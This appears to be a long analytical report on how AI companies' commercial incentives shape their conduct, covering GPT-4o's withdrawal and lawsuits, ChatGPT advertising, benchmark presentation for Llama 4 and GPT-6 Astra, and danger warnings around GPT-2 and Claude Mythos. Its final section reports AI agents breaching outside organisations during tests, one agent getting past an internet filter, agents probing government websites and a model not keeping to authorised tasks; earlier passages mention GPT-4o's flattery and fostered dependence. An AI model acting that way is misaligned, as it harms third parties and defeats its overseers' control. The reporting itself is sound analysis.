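Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week of the first removal. Over 33% described the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22% described it as a companion, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*. People who post about losing a chatbot are probably more attached to it than most users, so these percentages do not describe ChatGPT's users in general. More than 20,000 people signed a petition to keep the model, and some wrote to OpenAI's investors.

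The campaign was still active in October 2026. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports one supporter's proposal that OpenAI publish the finished model, without its training data or methods, so that others could run it. Developers could still pay to use GPT-4o in their own programs, but OpenAI planned to end that access on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

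OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o in August 2025 is good evidence that paying customers could change its plans. The model's later withdrawal shows that their influence had limits, though OpenAI lost little business by withdrawing it if few people still used it.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI in California. They claim that GPT-4o encouraged his dependence on it and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI rushed the model's safety tests to launch before Google's event. OpenAI has denied responsibility, arguing that he misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot repeatedly urged him to seek help. Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides.

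The claims in the lawsuits are still allegations. Raine died about two weeks before the flattering update, so that update cannot have contributed to his death. If GPT-4o did contribute, the fault lay in a version that OpenAI had kept in use for longer. The shortened tests of May 2024 may not explain his death either. They were designed to detect catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, so another month of testing might not have revealed a danger to a lonely teenager. Internal documents disclosed in court could provide better evidence of why OpenAI chose its launch date.

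Other users developed delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT. A New York Times article about such cases prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which examines the harms and compares OpenAI's public statements with its actions. Journalists had found cases from before April 2025, so withdrawing the update could not have solved the whole problem.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Advertising gives OpenAI more reason than subscriptions do to keep people in conversation, because each additional conversation is another chance to earn money. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee for ten messages or a thousand, and a thousand messages use more of OpenAI's compute. Subscriptions also give OpenAI a reason to please its users, who can cancel.

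Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had done research at OpenAI for two years, resigned the day the test began and explained why in The New York Times. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself and accepted that AI was expensive to run. She objected that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs because they thought it had no hidden purpose, and that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules but feared that the company would later have strong financial reasons to weaken those rules, as she believed Facebook had done.

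OpenAI had promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that it would not optimise ChatGPT for the time people spent using it. Hitzig's resignation is direct evidence that someone who knew the company well doubted these promises would last, but not that OpenAI has broken them. She also suggested that OpenAI was already trying to increase daily use, probably by making its models more flattering, but she relied on press reports, so her essay does not independently confirm them. The flattery of April 2025 came nine months before the advertising test, so advertising cannot explain it.

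Chatbot advertising still brings in little money. OpenAI had projected $2.5 billion of advertising revenue for 2026 and $100 billion a year by 2030, according to *OpenAI Appears to Be Missing Its Sales Goals by a Vast Margin* (Wilkins, 2026). The research company Emarketer expected OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon together to earn less than $1 billion from chatbot advertising in 2026. Even all of that would be under 3% of the roughly $35 billion of revenue OpenAI expected for the year. To approach $100 billion, OpenAI would need far more conversations in which to show advertisements, or much more valuable information about its users.

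## Benchmark scores used as advertising: Llama 4 and GPT-6 Astra

Developers also use test results to sell their models. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model. When a company announces a new model, it often publishes dozens of these scores. The company decides which version to test, with what settings and how many times, and which results to mention first. The scores can all be accurate and still give customers too high an opinion of the product.

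In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone could download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) promoted Maverick, the larger of the two available models, with a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking. It credited the score to "an experimental chat version".

### A ranking made from votes

Chatbot Arena is a website that began in 2023 with academic support and is run by an organisation called LMArena. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Simply counting wins would be unfair to models that had faced strong opponents, so LMArena calculates the scores that best fit all the votes together. Ignoring ties, the scores work like this:

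chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests, and one with a 17-point lead should win about 52%.

Chatbot Arena's votes record only which answer people prefer, so a developer can raise its model's score by making the answers more pleasant to read. The thumbs-up button in ChatGPT has the same weakness.

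### The Llama 4 that people could download

Testers soon noticed that Maverick behaved differently on Chatbot Arena than elsewhere. LMArena published more than 2,000 of Maverick's contests, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. That version ranked second, but dropped to fifth when LMArena adjusted the scores for length and formatting. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

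LMArena said Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to voters. The rules did not specifically forbid such customisation, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, and the model's name on the site included the word "Experimental". But Meta did not explain that the score belonged to a different model from the one it was releasing. Interconnects' *Llama 4* called the Arena score the flagship result of the launch.

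The fall to 32nd place exaggerates Maverick's weakness. Score differences between neighbouring models were often tiny, and Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked below some older models. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released version 15th of the 101 models then on Epoch's capabilities index. Maverick was a good model, but Meta's headline score made it look like one of the two best in the world.

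Some people also suspected that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the questions in other benchmarks. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied this and said performance was uneven because services were still setting the models up. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. His account supports the complaint that Meta chose different versions for different benchmarks, but not the suspicion that it trained on test questions. LeCun was a senior insider, but he had said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama.

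### How much luck adds to the best of 27

Three weeks after the launch, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined whether large companies had an unfair advantage on Chatbot Arena. It combined records of two million contests between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. A smaller sample, collected in early 2025, included 27 unreleased model versions that Meta had tested privately before launching Llama 4, and ten that Google had tested. Meta's total was 43 when a separate ranking for models that interpret images was included.

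Private testing lets a company publish its best result and withhold the rest. Even if Meta's 27 versions had been equally good, their scores would have differed by chance, because each version would have received a different sample of questions, opponents and voters. The standard error is the typical size of these chance differences, and the highest of the 27 scores would, on average, be about two standard errors above the true value.

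Singh and colleagues supplied the figure needed to turn this into points. They submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is about 11 points:

expected gain from luck = 2.0 × 11 = 22 points

Based on their scores, a model with a 22-point lead over an equally good rival would be expected to win 53% of their contests instead of 50%. That difference is small, but it can matter in a crowded ranking. Four other models scored between the two identical copies.

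Singh and colleagues reported in one passage that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. These figures cannot both follow from the same assumptions, because testing more versions should increase the gain. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the result depended on how much the simulated versions differed, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

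LMArena's estimate is reasonable. The standard error is 11 points after roughly 1,000 votes and about 6 after roughly 3,000. With 3,000 votes each, the best of 50 equally good versions should gain about 14 points from luck. Votes cast after the release also reduce the error. If a model gained 22 points by luck in its first 1,000 votes, only about 2 of those points should remain after another 9,000. But an advertisement that quotes the score on launch day appears before those later votes are cast.

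LMArena also argued that helping developers find their best model is useful. The versions differ in quality, so some of the gain from choosing among them is real. If their true scores typically varied by 20 points, for example, the highest-scoring of 27 would appear about 46 points above the average, about 35 from quality and 11 from luck. However, "quality" here means appeal to the Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing amounts of Arena data and raised its success rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but found limited benefits elsewhere. LMArena rejected that test as evidence about human votes because it used a language model as the judge.

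Luck alone probably cannot explain Llama 4's fall from second to 32nd. The two versions had noticeably different writing styles, which likely mattered more. The researchers could not see the private scores, so they do not know whether Meta chose the version that scored highest.

Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, a competitor whose models also appeared on Chatbot Arena. The researchers said that only some developers knew they could test many versions. LMArena replied that any developer could test many versions and that it had published its rules in March 2024. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the new model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes.

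### Two scores for the same model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with scores of 98% on a test of very hard mathematics, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on a test of hacking ability, where a high score is also a sign of danger. Further down, it lists Astra's losses to Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.1, which OpenAI disclosed but did not advertise. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, Astra scored 61.2, against 65.7 for Fable and 60.9 for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

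The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation created ARC-AGI-3 to measure how efficiently a model learns something new. The model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and has to work out their rules and goals. It scores higher the fewer moves it needs compared with people who played the same games. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported results on ARC-AGI tests in 2025, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

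A model needs software called a harness to pass it the state of the game and carry out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which treats all models alike, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which lets a model use memory features designed by its developer.

The main difference is what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before the launch, explains that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out much of the game again. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest parts. OpenAI's alternative kept the reasoning and summarised long histories. On a set of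 public games, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

OpenAI had a good argument for its method. It uses the same features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, so testing with them gives a better idea of what customers can do with Astra. The features also made the test cheaper. Astra's best run with the Provider Adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for its best run with the Standard harness. Even with its reasoning setting turned off, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter.

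But OpenAI put Astra's adapter score in a table beside other models' scores from the Standard harness:

| Model | OpenAI's launch table | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% |

In the launch table, Astra's score was almost 13 times Sol's and more than three times that of Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model. Under equal conditions, it was eight times Sol's and about twice Opus 5's. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had used its own harness for Astra and changed two settings, but the footnote did not include the lower score.

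The lower score was still a large gain. ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what frontier models could do. Astra's standing against other companies' models is less certain when each uses its best software. The technology news site TNW reported in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level.

### From a puzzle score to the "AGI era"

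OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch that people might later say artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived at about this time, and that "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. They also do not test economically valuable work, which is the standard in OpenAI's definition of AGI.

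The higher score spread widely in the press. TNW later acknowledged that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the two scores came from different harnesses. Journalists could have avoided the mistake, because ARC Prize published both Astra scores on launch day. Buntz (2026) put the lower one first in his headline that same day, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

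OpenAI changed several other scores after publishing its announcement. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the page. Astra's listed rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. On the mathematics test, OpenAI cut Claude Fable 5.1's score from 87.8% to 78%, raised it to 83%, and has since restored the original figure. Some changes helped competitors, including higher scores for two Anthropic models on a health test.

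OpenAI told Forlini that most results vary by a few percentage points between runs and that it had made corrections so that users could compare the models properly. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised, because developers often change a model's settings until just before launch. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that a company can also run a test repeatedly under different conditions to get a better score, which is known as "benchmaxxing". They complained that OpenAI had published very little about its internal test of false statements and had not even given the number of questions. Since OpenAI later reversed several of the changes, haste is at least as plausible an explanation as a plan to make Astra look better.

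A developer can also influence a benchmark by paying for it. OpenAI funded the mathematics test FrontierMath, but the public learnt of the funding only in December 2024, when the company used the test to promote an earlier model, o3. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had apparently told Epoch AI, which created the test, not to reveal the funding before then. Buyers had reason to want to know about the funding when judging o3's score of about 25%, though it does not prove that the score was wrong.

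### Effects on customers, rivals and spending

There is little direct evidence that headline scores change how much people buy or invest. Forlini writes that leading a ranking can help a company win customers and recruit engineers, but gives no figures. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched Astra, but customers could also try the model themselves, so its scores may not explain the surge. A better test would be a case in which a score changed while the product stayed the same. The correction to Llama 4's ranking was close to such a case, but Meta gave the model away, so there were no sales to compare.

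Rivals' release dates offer a little more evidence. Google took first place on Chatbot Arena on 14 November 2024, OpenAI overtook it on 20 November, and Google regained the lead with another version the next day. Singh and colleagues argue that nobody could develop and test a new model that quickly, so Google must have been testing several at once. Google may have timed its second version to answer OpenAI, but the dates alone don't prove it. Even if Google did, releasing a finished model a few days early would hardly speed up AI progress.

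Meta's reaction to the Llama 4 episode was much larger. LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. In June 2025 Meta hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, as part of a $14 billion deal and put him in charge of a new laboratory for frontier models. It also offered some researchers at rival companies as much as $100 million. Embarrassment over the Arena score Meta had quoted may have contributed to this spending, but the model's weaknesses would have given Zuckerberg good reason to rebuild his AI team anyway. Meta had advertised that the smaller Llama 4 model, Scout, could handle texts of up to 10 million tokens, which are words or parts of words. In an independent test with stories of about 120,000 tokens, Scout answered only 15.6% of questions correctly, while Google's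 Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% correctly.

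## Warnings of danger as publicity: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI's perfect hacking score for GPT-6 Astra could serve as both an advertisement and a warning. Critics think developers exploit this overlap by calling their models dangerous to make them sound impressive.

That accusation conflates three questions: whether a warning is true, whether the company issuing it is sincere, and whether the warning helps sales. A company may make money from a true warning that it issued sincerely, and a warning meant purely as advertising may be accurate.

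### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI had trained it on eight million web pages to predict the next word. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) reports record scores on several language tests and explains why the company withheld the full model. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abusive posts. It published only a smaller version, with about 8% as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

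OpenAI was fairly candid about GPT-2's limits. Even on familiar topics, the model wrote a reasonable passage only about half the time, and OpenAI knew that some other researchers could reproduce it. OpenAI hoped that delaying the release would give the field time to discuss when to publish such models, and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. Some headlines left out these caveats and simply called GPT-2 too dangerous to release.

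Researchers disagreed about the decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended it, arguing that AI research could progress sustainably only if researchers considered how people might misuse their models. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, questioned in MIT Technology Review whether the fanfare was warranted.

OpenAI released a larger version of GPT-2 in May, one about half the size of the full model in August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. The delay therefore limited access to the technology for only a few months. But Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a team at the Allen Institute and the University of Washington also held back their largest models,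 so OpenAI's example may have influenced them.

Outside researchers tested how people might misuse GPT-2. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's articles a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the August version. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI nevertheless reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no sign that anyone was doing it, and acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

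For about three months, anyone had been able to download a version of GPT-2 that readers found almost as convincing as the full model, and little harm seems to have followed. GPT-2 was probably not very dangerous. But OpenAI had also warned about future models, which it expected to be more likely to be misused once they wrote more reliably and coherently.

OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so the warning could not have brought it customers. The warning might have attracted investors or recruits, and the announcement did end by inviting readers to apply for jobs. Microsoft invested in OpenAI that year, but there is no good evidence that the warning influenced its decision, and Microsoft could see from the test results alone that the research was promising.

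### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are software flaws an attacker could use. It also says Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without catching it.

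Anthropic gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. It promised up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. Project Glasswing was therefore a free trial for some of the world's largest technology companies as well as a security programme. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, presented Mythos as Anthropic's most advanced model the same day, in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

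The announcement also drew publicity that few advertisers could have bought. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) recounts that Jerome Powell, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned the heads of the largest American banks about the model's risks. The governor of the Bank of England said the model might "crack the whole cyber risk world open". On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, and a week later it released a successor, Mythos 5.

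### Independent tests of the claims

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

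AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos finished the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to tell the two models apart. If two equally good models had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, one would lead by at least three about 37% of the time. Their scores differ more clearly on ExploitBench, which tests writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) and gives credit for partial progress. Mosk cites scores of 57.2 for Mythos and 40.7 for GPT-5.5.

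AISI's simulated network was easier to attack than a well-protected company's network. The model already had access, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against better defences.

A day after the announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that he felt the public had been "played". He objected that Mythos had demonstrated its skill with sandboxing turned off, which makes an attack easier because sandboxing confines a program and limits the damage malicious code can do. He also argued that models anyone could download already did a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was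 only incrementally better than other recent models.

Marcus's claim of incremental progress is more plausible for general ability than for hacking. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi relays an analysis by the technology writer Ramez Naam, who found that Mythos was above the trend for Anthropic's own models but only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's. This would mean that Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI and the field as a whole had not accelerated. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes the value of the comparison.

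In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit writing, and put Mythos seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% range: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (range: 1 to 5). Marcus was therefore probably wrong about exploit writing, though he judged the model before these results appeared. Some of the confusion arose because early comparisons with GPT-5.5 used a weaker version of Mythos than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

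Critics have a better case on finding vulnerabilities. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport points out that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 unknown vulnerabilities. He also cites an experiment by the security company AISLE in which small, cheap models recognised some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But as one of Newport's readers replied, AISLE had shown those models the faulty piece of code, often with a hint, whereas a real search begins with an entire program.

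The developers of curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data, provided a more realistic comparison. They had reportedly used several other AI scanners before they tried Mythos, which found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's main advantages in this work may be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

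Mosk compared the companies that had early access with Chinese and Russian companies, which Anthropic's rules excluded. The companies with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed and fixed reported ones as quickly as before. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. This is good evidence that Project Glasswing helped defenders, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the model's capabilities, because the partners also received free credits and may simply have searched harder.

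Anthropic's gravest warning was that attackers with a model like Mythos could do severe damage, which nobody could test directly while Anthropic restricted access to it. Some sceptics point to OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 without a catastrophe, but this is only weak reassurance because the public version restricts high-risk hacking requests and Mythos was better at writing exploits. Epoch AI expects that if everyone had a model like Mythos, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. The warning was therefore well founded, although some journalists exaggerated it by implying that every criminal would soon be able to shut down a power grid.

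### Whether the companies mean it

Newport calls the industry's warnings "doom trolling". *Dear AI Companies* compares Anthropic's June 2026 report on AI that might improve itself beyond human control to an imaginary announcement by Ford, in which the company admits that its pickup trucks may burst into flames but says it can do nothing while less cautious manufacturers exist. Newport argues that a company that believes its product could cause mass harm must stop making it and try to stop everyone else. If the company doesn't believe this, Newport argues, it is frightening millions of people to enrich its shareholders.

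His argument does not show that developers are insincere. A developer can believe that the danger is real and also that its rivals would go ahead without it, which is how Anthropic justifies its whole strategy. That belief is convenient for Anthropic and may be wrong, but the company can still hold it sincerely. The public would not accept the same excuse from Ford, partly because regulators can order every carmaker to recall dangerous vehicles. The comparison is a stronger argument for regulating AI than for concluding that its developers are lying.

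The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it was "demonstrably false" to call the idea of human extinction from AI a corporate publicity stunt, because the concern is decades older than OpenAI and Anthropic. In his testimony, published by openparliament.ca, he acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products and that they are partly motivated by a desire to make a lot of money. But he thinks they are frightened of what they are building and would like someone to defuse the race. The companies did not invent the concern, though their executives could still be repeating it for publicity.

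The careers of Anthropic's founders are more informative. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement in 2019, which warned about misuse and explained the decision to withhold a model. This was seven years before Mythos, at a laboratory that had no such product to sell. People who saw warnings only as advertising would also have had little reason to accept the cost of holding back the first Claude.

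Restricting Mythos is weaker evidence of sincerity because it may have cost Anthropic less. The model was expensive to use, and Anthropic might not have had enough computing power to offer it to everyone. Some of the richest potential customers could also still use it. The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus don't prove much either, because a prospectus is a legal document.

Sincere people can still choose their words with customers in mind. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends reading the documents that accompany a new model as advertising for customers and investors, though it adds that this does not make everything in them false. This seems a sensible way to read the Mythos announcement, in which Anthropic chose the examples and left independent testers to establish the limits.

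### Whether warnings bring in money

*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists ways talk of extinction might benefit technology companies. Such talk can make their products seem powerful, encourage investment, give executives influence over regulation, and distract from legal problems such as copyright and surveillance. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that even protesters can help the companies, because treating AI as a single threatening force supports exaggerated claims about what the products can do.

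These mechanisms are plausible, but listing possible benefits does not show that any of them occurred. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, distinguishes whether investment is rising from whether talk of extinction is causing the rise, two questions that critics often merge. It also considers the related claim that such talk lets technology executives dominate debates about AI policy, and concludes that their prominence more likely comes from the power and resources they already have.

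The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* relies mainly on timing. Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", a long essay on the dangers of AI, in January 2026, and Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion 17 days later. The magazine treats this as no coincidence and calls the essay a pitch deck as well as a warning. But a deal of that size usually takes longer than 17 days to negotiate, so many of the investors had probably been considering it before the essay appeared. Anthropic also publishes warnings and raises money so often that some of them would fall close together by chance. The essay's content is better evidence for the magazine's view than its timing, since an investor who believes that AI will transform civilisation has a reason to want shares in a company building it.

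The timing of the Mythos announcement does not suggest that the warning had a large effect on revenue. Anthropic announced a run rate of $30 billion the day before it presented the model, so the warning cannot have caused the earlier growth. Sales kept rising afterwards, but coding tools were already driving that growth, and few customers could use Mythos. The $100 million of free credits for Mythos, even valued at full price, equalled less than 1% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

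Mythos is nevertheless the case in which a warning was most likely to help sales, because the ability that made the model dangerous was also the service on offer. If a bank's chief executive hears that Mythos could help criminals break into the bank's systems, the bank has an obvious reason to want Mythos to check them first. GPT-2's ability to write fake news gave businesses no comparable reason to buy it, and the possibility of human extinction gives them no comparable reason to buy AI models. Anthropic has not published how much the participants paid once their credits ran out, which would be the most useful figure for judging the warning's effect on sales.

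Warnings can also lose a company business. In August 2026 Altman complained on a podcast that many people building AI had raced ahead while speaking of a 25% chance that it would destroy the world, which made it seem "really scary". Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* reports that he also thought the field had explained AI's benefits poorly. His complaint is evidence that at least one leading seller considers such talk bad publicity. But he competes with Anthropic, which is especially known for its warnings, and he also attributed slow adoption to people's habits.

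Governments may respond to a claim of danger by restricting the product. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic suspended access to both models to comply with US export controls. It restored access on 1 July, according to a notice quoted by Willison (2026). The controls interrupted sales for almost three weeks. The government may have been reacting to the models' abilities rather than to Anthropic's descriptions of them, but a company that tells officials its products matter to national security should not expect them to treat those products like ordinary software.

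*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best experiments on public reactions, three online studies in which 10,800 people read news headlines. Some headlines described AI as a possible catastrophe, and others covered its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, and reading about catastrophe did not reduce that concern. This is evidence against the claim that warnings of extinction make the public forget about bias or other present problems. The experiments did not test whether the same headlines would make someone more willing to pay for a chatbot or buy shares in its developer.

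The evidence on investors covers their response to new models, not to warnings. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 releases of frontier models. Over the three trading days around a release, the shares most sensitive to AI beat the least sensitive by an average of 1.1%, after an adjustment for market movements. Around 36 releases by less prominent developers, the gap was 0.3%. Investors thus seem to respond to frontier models, but a release also reveals a model's abilities, test scores and price, which makes the effect of any warning hard to separate. A fairer test would compare similar models released with and without prominent warnings, but there may be too few for a reliable answer.

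Rivals also had a new model to react to, so it is hard to tell whether the warning itself affected them. Brin would have had reason to hurry Google's employees even if Anthropic had presented Mythos simply as excellent at programming. GPT-5.5 reached AISI's testers within weeks of the announcement, too soon for OpenAI to have developed it in response. But OpenAI also began offering vetted security professionals a less restricted version of its technology, and Epoch AI notes that its Daybreak programme added to the money going into finding vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's warning encouraged that work, some of the competition it provoked was over repairing software.

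## The calls to slow down in 2026 and Anthropic's stock market listing

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide how much work and revenue to give up after their models had attacked outside organisations. By late September, OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so both had strong commercial reasons to keep going.

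In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of hacking ability. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites.

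### What the companies stopped and what they released

On 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet its stricter controls. Larger restrictions followed:

| Made public | What the company held back | How long | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release | Two weeks | Some idle computing power |
| 18 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | A later start for one future model |
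| 31 August | Anthropic: outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Slower training |
| 25 September | OpenAI: other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards | Delayed research |
| 28 September | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Replaced by GPT-6.2 before December | Up to two months of lost sales |

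OpenAI gives the August dates in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic describes its measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The September entries come from press reports, and the costs are estimates based on what each company stopped.

OpenAI probably lost little money by stopping part of its training in August. It was on course to spend about $80 billion in 2026, so even stopping the whole company for two weeks would have wasted only about $3 billion. It could also use some of the idle chips to serve customers.

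Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a bigger sacrifice. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably keep to the tasks OpenAI had authorised. At the end of November, OpenAI's run rate was nearly 20% below its internal outlook, a gap of roughly $12 billion a year. The missing model could account for some of the gap if that outlook still assumed an October release, but customers' disappointment with GPT-6.2 probably accounts for much of it.

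The decision is good evidence that a developer will give up sales for safety even while it is asking investors for money. However, a company that cared only about profit might have made the same choice as OpenAI, because another attack on an outside company could have brought lawsuits and frightened business customers.

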